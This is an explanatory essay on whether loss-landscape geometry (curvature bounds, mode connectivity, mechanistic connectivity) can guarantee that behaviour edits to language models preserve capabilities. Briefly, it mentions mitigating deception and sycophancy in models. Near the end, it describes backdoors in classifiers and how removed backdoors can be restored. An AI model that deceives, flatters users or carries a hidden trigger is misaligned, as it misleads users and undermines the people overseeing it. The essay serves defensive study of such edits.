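# Can loss landscape geometry guarantee that behaviour edits preserve capabilities?

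## What a guarantee would have to say

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose output for a given input depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, and afterwards they often want to change one thing about the model, such as making it stop lying under pressure, refuse to help with weapons, or forget the text of a book. A *behaviour edit* is a change to a trained model's weights that should alter one behaviour and leave everything else alone. Leaving everything else alone is hard because the model's abilities share the same weights. An edit against dishonesty can also make the model worse at arithmetic, and nobody can tell whether it has by looking at the weights.

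Researchers treat a model's average error, its *loss*, as a height above each possible setting of the weights, and call the resulting surface the *loss landscape*. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys evidence that good settings of the weights form large connected regions, and that paths of low loss connect separately trained networks. If a model is in a broad, flat region, its developers may be able to improve its behaviour by changing the weights slightly, without raising the loss. Can findings like these guarantee that a behaviour edit preserves the model's capabilities?

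Loss landscape geometry cannot guarantee that an edit preserves all of a model's capabilities, but it can guarantee something much narrower. It helps to rank edits by the damage they are likely to do, and under explicit assumptions it gives upper bounds on that damage. These bounds apply only to the data on which the loss was measured, and they tend to be either too loose to be useful or dependent on assumptions that large models violate. They don't limit how much an edit strong enough to change behaviour could damage abilities that nobody listed beforehand.

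The question matters in practice because behaviour edits now take little time and compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). Each method ran for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, without retraining a model from scratch, and the best ones reduced all ten failures. To check for lost capabilities, the researchers tested exam knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the base model's. A method could therefore pass despite a smaller loss on these tests or any loss in an ability they didn't cover. Anthropic, the AI company where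 much of the work took place, acknowledges that accepted methods may have degraded important capabilities that nobody measured.

Such damage is common enough to have a name, the "safety tax", which *SAVeR²* (2026) defines as the drop in a model's reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. The drop can be large. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own output raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with training on the original examples. Reasoning degraded more the further the training examples were from the model's own way of writing. These results suggest that much of the drop is avoidable, which is why developers would like to know in advance which edits will cause it.

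### Slopes and curvature

If we put all of a model's weights in one list, a model with seven billion weights is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions, and editing the model moves that point. The *edit vector* is the edited weights minus the original weights. Its direction shows which weights change and in what proportions. Its length, or *norm*, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

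*Capability loss* is the model's average error on the *reference set*, a finite set of examples that stand for the abilities its developers want to keep. The set may contain a few hundred examples or a few million. The *gradient* is the slope of the capability loss at the model's current weights. It has one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. *Curvature* along a direction is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move that way. Where the slope is close to zero, the loss stays nearly constant over a long distance if the curvature is low, but soon rises sharply if it is high.

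The *Hessian* is the table of all the second derivatives of the loss, with a row and a column for every weight, and it gives the curvature in every direction. For seven billion weights it would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to write out, so researchers approximate it or compute its effect on one direction at a time. Its *eigenvectors* are mutually perpendicular directions that let the increase in loss from an edit be split into separate parts, and the *eigenvalue* of each is the curvature along it. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes large eigenvalues as marking steep directions and small ones as marking flat regions.

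With θ for the original weights, Δ for the edit vector, g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, the loss after a short edit is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

If the gradient is zero, only the last term contributes. It equals half the sum, over all the eigenvectors, of the eigenvalue times the square of the edit vector's component along that eigenvector.

Whether the gradient is zero depends on the loss. A well-trained model should be at a minimum of its training loss, where the gradient is zero, but this assumption can be wrong. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the Hessian eigenvalues of an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights on Wikipedia text and found extremely large negative ones. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in that direction, which cannot happen at a minimum. The paper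 calls this result only indicative, because OpenAI's training data is unknown to the researchers. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by using a different loss, the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the edited model's, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is zero before any edit and can never be negative, so its gradient at the starting point is zero however well the model was trained.

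### A model with two weights

Take a model with only two weights, x and y, both currently at zero, and let its capability loss be

½(100x² + 0.01y²).

The curvature is 100 along x and 0.01 along y. An edit of length 1 raises the loss by 0.005 along y and by 50 along x. The second increase is ten thousand times the first, so you can tell almost nothing about how much an edit will raise the loss from its length alone.

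Suppose an editor aims a step of length 1 along y but misses by one degree in the direction of x. The x component is the sine of one degree, about 0.0175, and adds ½ × 100 × 0.0175², or about 0.015, to the loss. The y component still adds just under 0.005. The total increase is about 0.020, four times that of the intended step, and three quarters of it comes from the x component, which makes up 0.03% of the squared length. A miss of ten degrees raises the loss by about 1.5, or three hundred times the intended increase.

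The length of an edit matters too, because the loss increase grows with its square. An edit of length 100 along the flat direction raises the loss by 50, the same as an edit of length 1 along the steep one. A long enough edit can therefore raise the loss substantially even where curvature is low.

Real networks resemble this toy. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) describes the usual finding that most eigenvalues of their Hessians are close to zero and a few are very large. An editor working with two weights can avoid x, but an editor working with billions has to estimate the steep directions from a limited sample of data, and the estimate will be off by some angle.

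The editor also cannot pick just any flat direction, because the edit has to change the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured curvature along weight directions that carry a persona, taken from the weight changes of fine-tuned models. Their summed curvature was 6.92 times that of a matched set of random directions, and none of them was flat. The loss in that experiment measured behaviour rather than general capability, so the figure does not directly show how much capability an edit would lose, but it is a good reason not to treat a behaviour edit as a random step.

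### Four things to name

A guarantee that an edit will preserve capabilities must take this form: if the premises P hold, every edit in the set E raises the capability loss on the reference set R by at most ε. The guarantee can be checked only if P, E, R and ε are all specified.

CurvDelta is a good example because Xiao and colleagues specify all of them. Their method adapts a language model to a new task while confining the edit vector to directions of low estimated curvature. The guarantee covers edits that stay within these directions and are short enough. To check the length, they multiply the squared length of the change in each part of the network by the highest curvature left in the permitted directions there, and the sum of these products must not exceed 2ε. An edit that leaves the permitted directions is not covered, however short it is.

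A claim that an edit "preserves capabilities" can't be true or false until it specifies which capabilities. A guarantee covers only those that its reference set exercises. Xiao and colleagues used 256 examples of web text as the reference set when they taught models mathematics and programming. A model could lose an ability that those examples don't exercise without any change in the measured loss. The same edit can also be judged good or bad depending on which ability is tested. When Kalra and colleagues studied the move from general pretraining to mathematical training, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, held up better if the steps were small enough to stay close to the pretrained model, while scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gained from larger steps.

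The tolerated loss, ε, is an average, so an edit can stay within it despite a large increase on a few examples. If the loss rises by 10 on one example in a thousand and doesn't change on the rest, the average rises by 0.01. If that example is the only one about drug dosages, the edit passes the test but leaves the model unfit for use in a hospital. A KL divergence of 0.01 also doesn't translate into a known number of points on an exam.

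Problems usually start with the premises, and CurvDelta has two main premises. The first is that the quadratic formula above holds over the whole length of the edit. The second is that the curvature is block-diagonal, meaning that the effect on the loss of changing several parts of the network together is the sum of the effects of changing each alone. (CurvDelta also approximates the curvature within each part.) Granziol and Juarev tested the block-diagonal assumption by comparing the true Hessian's effect on a random direction with its effect when all interaction between layers is ignored. The average relative error was 0.94 on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 1.21 on a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion. An error of 1 is as large as the quantity being approximated. They used the ordinary training loss and treated whole layers as blocks, so they did not test CurvDelta's own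 matrix, but their result gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

In the CurvDelta paper, Xiao and colleagues made a Llama model with 3 billion weights forget facts about invented authors. They then compared how much its outputs drifted on the material it was meant to keep with the upper limit from their theorem. In the strictest setting, at the lowest learning rate, the limit was about 0.000000012 and the measured drift was 0.013, about a million times as much. In all nine settings, the drift was at least about 2,400 times the limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to the simplified curvature model and not to the real network. The method was still useful, since its drift of 0.013 compares with 0.043 for LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning with few trainable numbers, and stricter settings reliably gave less drift. The geometry therefore put the edits in the right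 order but vastly underestimated the size of the drift, which a guarantee would have to get right.

### Three strengths of claim

Claims about the landscape also differ in strength, and much confusion comes from mistaking a weak claim for a strong one.

The weakest kind of claim is an *observed regularity*, in which researchers tried many cases and nearly all came out the same way. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that random changes to the weights, up to a certain size, leave a large model's benchmark scores almost unchanged, while a change of the same size in the worst direction destroys them. These findings can both be true because a random change almost never points in the worst direction, but training does not change the weights in random directions.

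A *local approximation*, such as the quadratic formula, is more informative because it estimates how much each particular edit will raise the loss. It becomes exact as the edit shrinks to zero, but how large an edit can be before the approximation stops being usable has to be measured. Kalra and colleagues do this for training steps by lengthening a step until the loss begins to rise, which takes five or six evaluations of the model. In a small image classifier, the quadratic prediction of that point closely matched the measured one throughout training. They describe that setting as simplistic, and we shouldn't assume the same agreement for a large edit to a language model.

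The strongest claim is a bound on the loss increase that holds for every edit of a given size, including edits in harmful directions. In the textbook version, if the slope is zero at the start and the curvature never exceeds C in any direction, anywhere the edit might lead, then an edit of length r raises the loss by at most ½Cr². Song and Zheng give a related bound for averaging two models, in which the average model's loss exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most C/8 times the squared distance between the two models. In the two-weight example, C is 100, so the bound for an edit of length 1 is 50. This bound holds in every direction and is exact along x, but it is ten thousand times too high along y. For a real network, C is also hard to find, because measuring the curvature at the model's present position puts no limit on the curvature nearby.

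In the same work on random changes, Chen and colleagues prove a bound for every edit of a given length without using the ceiling. This bound applies to a model with random noise added to its weights, not to the model as trained.

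## Low-loss paths between trained networks

Curvature describes the loss near one setting of the weights. An edit moves the weights to a different setting, so it also matters how the loss changes between the two, and whether low-loss settings form one connected region or several separate ones. Researchers have studied these questions since 2014, mostly on image classifiers.

They call a setting at which training has settled a *mode*. Two modes θ_A and θ_B have *mode connectivity* if some path of low loss joins them, however winding. They have *linear mode connectivity* if the loss stays low on the straight line between them. The points on that line are

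θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B,

with α running from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two networks' weights. The *loss barrier* is the largest rise of the loss above the interpolated loss of the endpoints:

B = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }.

If the endpoints have losses of 2.0 and 2.2, and the largest rise comes halfway, where the loss is 2.6, the barrier is 2.6 minus the interpolated endpoint loss of 2.1, or 0.5. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses this definition. Other papers, such as *BUMP* (2026), subtract the plain mean of the two endpoint losses, which gives the same barrier when those losses are equal.

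### From straight lines to curves

In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. Across seven models, the loss mostly fell smoothly along this line. On the straight line between two networks trained from different random seeds, however, there was a barrier, where the loss rose before falling again.

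A model with two weights shows how two perfect solutions can have a bad average. The model computes w₁w₂x and should output 1 when x is 1. Any two weights whose product is 1 are perfect, including (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). The average of these is (1.25, 1.25), whose product is about 1.56, so the squared error is about 0.32. But lowering w₁ gradually from 2 to 0.5 while keeping w₂ equal to 1/w₁ keeps the error at zero all the way. The two solutions therefore have mode connectivity but not linear mode connectivity.

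The smooth slope turned out to be specific to easy problems. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) found it again on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but not on harder image datasets, where the loss stayed near its starting value for most of the line. When the line started a little later in training, it crossed a barrier. For two of the networks, this happened when the line started at about step 16 of 62,560 or later.

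In 2018 two groups independently found that curved paths avoid the barriers between separately trained networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) joined two trained networks by a path with fixed endpoints and one adjustable bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the straight line between two VGG-16 networks reached a test error of 90%, the same as random guessing. On a smooth curve between the same networks, the error never exceeded 7.01%, about the same as at the endpoints. For a small language model, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 79 at the endpoints and peaked at 616 on the straight line but at only 84 on the curve.

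In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) connected two trained networks with a chain of intermediate ones. They moved each intermediate network downhill in loss, at right angles to the chain, and added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. They repeated this for ten trained networks of each architecture. For the deep architectures on CIFAR-10, test error rose by at most half a percentage point along the path.

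These paths can fairly be called "essentially flat", but the description is relative. For one deep network on CIFAR-100, training loss rose eightfold along the path, from 0.010 to 0.081, and test error rose from 26.3% to 27.7%. Draxler and colleagues also point out that they sampled the path densely because they have no limit on how steep the loss can be between sampled points. Their results therefore show low loss at many points on the path but don't prove it for every point.

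### When the straight line is enough

A behaviour edit usually starts from a trained model, so the most relevant experiments compare two networks that share part of their training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights.

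When the copies shared only their random starting weights, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one trained on MNIST. The barrier shrank as the copies shared more training. It disappeared (a rise in error of less than two percentage points) after 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Frankle and colleagues tested whether the barrier disappeared only because the copies had less time left to drift apart. They gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after the split, and the results hardly changed.

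In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) moved the split to the end of pretraining. They fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet model, training them further on a narrower task such as reading chest X-rays or recognising clip art. Two copies fine-tuned on the same task had no barrier between them, but two networks trained on that task from random weights did, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned copies also stayed closer together in weight space. On clip art, they were 178 apart, compared with 822 for the networks trained from scratch.

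This is encouraging for editing, since an edited model and its original share all of pretraining. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can end up in a few separate regions of the loss landscape instead of one.

### Reordering hidden units

Networks trained separately can still be similar apart from the order of their hidden units. A hidden unit is one of the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. If we swap two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. This is called *permutation symmetry*. Write W₁ for the weights into the layer, W₂ for the weights out of it and P for the matrix that reorders the units. Then replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ leaves every output unchanged,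 provided any constants added to the units move with them. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same loss, and chance determines which one a training run ends in.

Suppose network A has two hidden units. One passes on the input x₁ when it is positive and has an outgoing weight of 1, and the other does the same for x₂ with an outgoing weight of −1. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Averaging their weights makes both outgoing weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If we reorder B's units to match A's before averaging, the average is A.

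Barriers between unaligned networks can be large even when the networks perform equally well. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared all 1,225 pairs among 50 small transformers, each about 99% accurate on the same mathematical task. The error at the worst point between two networks averaged 56% across pairs and was never below 18%.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, wrote algorithms that search for a good reordering of a network's units, and used them to remove the loss barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. They argue that, after reordering, a landscape often has nearly a single low-loss region, though they also give a counterexample. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that this evidence shows only that a suitable reordering exists for each pair of networks, not that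 one reordering connects a network to all the others at once. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts earlier work in which, even after reordering, the averaged units varied too little from input to input until researchers rescaled them.

Large language models are harder. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, found that matching weights by similarity, the approach of Ainsworth and colleagues, lowered the barrier between two language models of 160 million weights only from 6.28 to 6.04. Transformers have further symmetries, however. One can rotate the coordinates in which the layers pass information to each other, or multiply one matrix by another and cancel the effect in the next matrix. Li and Shen adjusted these transformations in both models at once,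 by gradient descent on the loss along the line between them. Most of their pairs were Pythia models, with one of each pair trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. These are the barriers on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| Pair of models | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 5.90 | 0.06 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
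| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Li and Shen describe the barrier of 0.18 at 160 million weights as near zero and those of the billion-weight models as small. For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity rises from about 13 at the ends of the path to 15.7 in the middle, a noticeable but modest increase. For OLMo it rises from about 11 to 52, a serious barrier. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training also play a role.

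### Why barriers arise

Reordering explains why many barriers exist but not how high they are. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derived an estimate from distance and curvature. Let d be the difference θ_B − θ_A, and let H_A and H_B be the Hessians at the two ends. Both networks have finished training, so the slope is zero at each. The quadratic formula then gives two estimates of the loss at α:

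- from A: L(θ_A) + ½α² dᵀH_A d
- from B: L(θ_B) + ½(1 − α)² dᵀH_B d

Multiplying the estimate from A by 1 − α and the estimate from B by α, adding them, and subtracting the interpolated endpoint loss leaves

B(α) ≈ ½α(1 − α) dᵀ[αH_A + (1 − α)H_B]d.

If the curvature is similar at both networks, the loss barrier halfway along the line between them is about an eighth of the curvature along that line times the squared distance between them. Song and Zheng's bound for averaged models has the same form but uses the highest curvature in any direction. The estimate here uses only the curvature along the line, measured at its ends, so it is smaller than the bound, but the actual barrier can exceed it.

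On a small image classifier, Singh and colleagues found that the estimates were roughly the right size, even though the networks lay far apart. But it is easy to find cases where the formula fails. They illustrate barriers with a one-weight loss, (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1. The curvature at each minimum is 8 and the distance between them is 2, so the formula gives a barrier of 4, when the true barrier is 1. The formula would underestimate the barrier between two flat-bottomed valleys with a steep wall between them, giving almost no barrier.

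Singh and colleagues also offer a metaphor for why shared training helps. Training runs descend a mountainside with ridges at different heights, and runs that part near the top can end up on opposite sides of a high ridge. In their experiments, copies split off after the first few passes through the data soon had a loss barrier between them, while copies split off much later had only a small one. The metaphor was fitted to observations, and the abstract of a later talk on the same work, ICML's *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, still describes the geometric origins of barriers as "poorly understood".

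Curvature affects training even where there is no loss barrier. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, built low-loss paths between image classifiers with the method of Draxler and colleagues and measured the curvature along them. The curvature rose sharply away from the endpoints, although the loss stayed almost flat. They then placed models partway along a path and continued training, allowing movement only along the path. The models drifted back to the nearer endpoint, and drifted faster with smaller batches or larger steps, both of which make training noisier. Noise keeps pushing the weights up the sides of the low-loss valley, which raises the loss more where the sides are steeper, so on average the weights drift towards the wider part.

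Points of equal loss may not be equally safe places to start an edit. If the curvature is higher in the middle of a low-loss path between two trained networks, the same small edit can do more damage there than at either end.

### What a path tells an editor

Suppose that the straight line from the original weights θ to the edited weights θ + Δ has no barrier. Then for any fraction t of the edit between 0 and 1,

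L(θ + tΔ) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ) + tL(θ + Δ).

If the capability loss is 2.0 before the edit and 2.1 after it, applying half the edit gives a loss of at most 2.05. This guarantee is useful to a developer who wants to weaken an edit. However, the developer has to measure the loss of the fully edited model first, so the path can't be a reason to believe that the edit was harmless.

The guarantee also covers only the segment. Multiplying the edit vector by 1.5 takes the model past the endpoint, where the inequality no longer applies. In the one-weight example, the loss is zero at θ = 1 but 9 at θ = 2, much higher than the barrier between the minima. Leaving the line sideways is no safer, as the ten-degree miss in the two-weight model showed. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found whole volumes of low loss connecting many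 trained networks, so low loss is not confined to single paths. But they found these volumes by searching for low loss, and an editor has no reason to expect that a desired change in behaviour lies in the same directions.

Whether a path counts as low-loss also depends on the data used to measure it. Along one of Garipov and colleagues' paths, between two Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the training loss never exceeds 0.037, against 0.035 at the endpoints, and the networks make no errors on the training images. On the test images, the error at the worst point is 10.4%, more than twice that of the endpoints. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so this path fails even on new data of the same kind.

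Li and Shen's language models give a more worrying example. The aligned pair of Pythia models with 1 billion weights has a barrier of only 0.23 on WikiText. But on PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing would score 50%, the merged model scores 56% and the original 71%. On easy school science questions, the score falls from 57% to 37%. Li and Shen acknowledge that low barriers on WikiText do not yet mean that abilities are intact, and think more alignment training might help. They also tuned the alignment on WikiText's training text. A tenth of the way along the line between the largest Pythia models, perplexity on WikiText is lower than at either end, so the tuning probably fitted the path to that kind of text as well as aligning the models.

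A broader reference set would help, but averaging would still hide losses. Take 100 capabilities with equal weight, each with a loss of 0.5. If one of them rises to 2.5 and the rest stay put, the average becomes

(99 × 0.5 + 2.5) / 100 = 0.52,

a rise of 0.02. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, that one capability has gone from about 61% to 8%. On a plot of the loss along a path, a rise of 0.02 would look flat. A rise of 0.18, which Li and Shen count as near zero, would leave room for nine of the 100 capabilities to collapse in this way.

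If no capability improves, a strict enough limit on the average loss protects each one. To ensure that no single loss rises by more than 0.1, the developer would have to keep the average of the 100 losses from rising by more than 0.001. If some capabilities improve, even a limit of zero may not be enough. One capability can collapse without raising the average if the losses on the other 99 each fall by about 0.02.

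## Networks with equal loss that work in different ways

Two networks can reach the same answers on a reference set in different ways. Suppose that in a set of photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network classifies the photographs by the animal's shape and another by the ground. Both get every photograph right and disagree only on photographs outside the set, such as a cow on a beach. An edit that turned one network into the other would leave the capability loss unchanged.

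### How to tell two mechanisms apart

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether low-loss paths join networks like these. They treat each image as the product of independent factors, such as shape and background. An *intervention* changes one factor and leaves the others alone, for example by putting the same cow on sand. Doing this to every image in a dataset D, with new values chosen at random, produces a *counterfactual dataset* D_i for factor i. A network with weights θ is *invariant* to the intervention if its loss stays the same:

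L(θ; D_i) = L(θ; D).

Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. The shape network is invariant to changes in background and the ground network to changes in shape, so they are dissimilar. A path has *mechanistic connectivity* if the loss stays low along it on every counterfactual dataset.

A mechanism in this sense is the set of input attributes that a network depends on. The definition does not cover the calculation inside the network, and the attributes identified depend on which interventions the researchers think to try.

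To get networks with known mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the image's class. The box's position is easier to learn than the object's appearance, so a ResNet-18 trained on these images came to rely on the box. A ResNet-18 trained on images without boxes ignored the box. Moving the box at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy and made no difference to the second's.

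A curved path with one adjustable bend, like those Garipov and colleagues used, connected the two networks and kept accuracy high throughout. The straight line between them had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units. None of the paths had mechanistic connectivity. This is partly true by definition, because the two networks rely on different things, and that has to change somewhere along any path between them.

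The curved path should not be surprising either. Lubana and colleagues derive from earlier theory that if networks have slightly more units than the task needs, a continuous zero-loss path joins any two that have zero loss, even if they rely on different features of the input. A low-loss curve between an original model and an edited one is therefore no evidence that they work in the same way.

### Building a barrier on purpose

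Their next experiment was closer to a behaviour edit. They took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them for 100 passes through images without boxes, aiming to remove this reliance. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when there was one. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. But large steps also destroy much of what the network learned before, so the network needs almost as much data as a new one.

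Lubana and colleagues concluded that an editor could change the mechanism by creating a barrier deliberately. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, minimises a sum of three terms:

L_clean + L_barrier + L_inv / K,

where K is the number of classes. L_clean is the ordinary loss on a small set of images without boxes. For L_barrier, the method picks a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the original ones, measures the loss there on images with boxes, and penalises any departure from a target of 1. This pushes the network to a place where the line back to the original crosses high ground. L_inv penalises differences between the network's average internal representation of a class with boxes and without them.

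They tested the method on networks trained with boxes in part of the data, giving each method 2,500 clean images. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had boxes:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box moved at random | 23.6% | 73.4% |
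| Box kept, image swapped for another class | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still predicts the label mostly from the box. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, its accuracy hardly depends on the box, and it does no better than chance when the box is the only information about the label.

The results were less clear-cut on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a cue that combines position and colour. When 90% of the training images had cues, the network still predicted the class indicated by the cue on 46% of swapped images, compared with 58% after ordinary fine-tuning.

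A barrier also doesn't determine which new mechanism the network adopts. In one experiment, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to each CIFAR-10 image. When the researchers left out L_inv, with cues in 70% of the training data, the network learned to avoid the class the clothing indicated, and its accuracy was 74.6% without the cue and 28.2% with it.

A developer who checked for preserved capabilities with a reference set from the original training data, boxes included, would see accuracy fall by 27 points (second row of the table) and reject the successful edit. The same developer would accept ordinary fine-tuning, even though it left the unwanted habit almost intact.

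### Does a straight path mean the same mechanism?

Based on these experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if there is a barrier on the straight line between them that no symmetry of the architecture removes. The exception for symmetries is needed because the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) in the earlier two-weight example compute the same function despite the barrier between them. Nobody can search all the symmetries of a large model, so an observed barrier is only provisional evidence of different mechanisms.

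The converse, that linearly connected networks share their mechanisms, would be more useful to someone editing a model. If it were true, a flat loss along the straight line between the original and edited models would show that the edited model still works in the same way, even on untested inputs.

The converse is false in general. Let a model output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for the shape of a cow and −1 for that of a camel, and x₂ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training photographs the two always agree, so any weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the shape, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the ground. The weights at every point on the line between them, (1 − α, α), also add up to 1, so the training loss is zero along the whole line. But for a cow on sand, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. Lubana and colleagues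 acknowledge this exception for linear models in their conclusion.

They prove a restricted form of the converse, for networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of the hidden units. Each unit passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the input is held fixed while the weights move in a straight line from one zero-loss network to another, each unit's value changes at a constant rate except where the unit switches on or off, and there its graph bends upwards. Upward bends cannot cancel in an average, so the output can stay constant only if no unit switches. If the loss is zero along the whole line, the same units must therefore be active in both networks for every input.

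Lubana and colleagues then argue that networks relying on attributes of different complexity must have different units active, so a barrier separates them however their units are reordered. They present this as support for the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms, but it is an argument for the converse. Proving the conjecture would require showing that networks with the same mechanism can always be aligned, and they have only experimental evidence for that.

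The theorem also allows linear connections between networks that use different attributes of equal complexity, as in the cow example. The researchers think this is unlikely in practice because gradient descent would tend to learn all such attributes at once.

The general converse has no proof, and the evidence for it is mixed. It held in the fine-tuning experiments, where the linearly connected networks responded alike to the counterfactual images. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines which examples pairs of linearly connected networks both classify correctly, and concludes that the ability to interpolate is "only loosely related to functional similarity".

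Other writers assume the converse, that networks with different mechanisms always have a loss barrier between them. An Alignment Forum post, *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm*, attributes this claim to Lubana and colleagues as a finding about image models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, correctly warns that networks with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

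Even networks that agree on every possible input can respond differently to an edit. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two ways of adding numbers modulo p, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock. A lookup table stores each answer separately, while a shared rule uses the same calculation for all of them. With p = 5, which gives 25 sums, the lookup table allows 100 independent small changes to the predicted probabilities and the shared rule allows only 4. An editor could correct one entry in the table without changing the others, but changing the rule would alter other sums as well. Lubana and colleagues would call these two networks mechanistically similar, since their definition depends only on behaviour.

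### The dilemma of connected edits

The converse, if true, would also be a problem for anyone trying to change a model's behaviour. An edit that kept the model linearly connected to the original would leave the mechanism of the unwanted behaviour in place, and it might preserve capabilities because it had changed so little. An edit that replaced the mechanism would have to cross a loss barrier, so the straight-line inequality would no longer limit the loss of a partial edit.

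Ordinary fine-tuning with small steps had this problem. It preserved accuracy on images with boxes because it preserved the network's reliance on the boxes. A safety edit could fail similarly if it taught a model to refuse the harmful requests in its training examples but didn't change what makes the model comply with differently worded ones.

But the dilemma does not always hold. In the cow example, an editor can move from (0, 1) to (1, 0), replacing the mechanism completely, without raising the loss at any point. Crossing a barrier does not have to reduce accuracy much either. On images without boxes, accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower after connectivity-based fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning.

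Following a curved path through the loss landscape can also remove an unwanted behaviour. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a small amount of clean data to find a low-loss curve between two image classifiers that both contained a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer. From a tenth to nine tenths of the way along the curve, the models kept high accuracy on clean images and resisted the trigger.

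A barrier doesn't guarantee a lasting change, though. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), every model cleaned of a backdoor had a large error barrier between it and the backdoored original. But models cleaned by the usual methods were still close to the original along the connecting path, and the backdoor was easier to restore in them than in a model that had moved further away.

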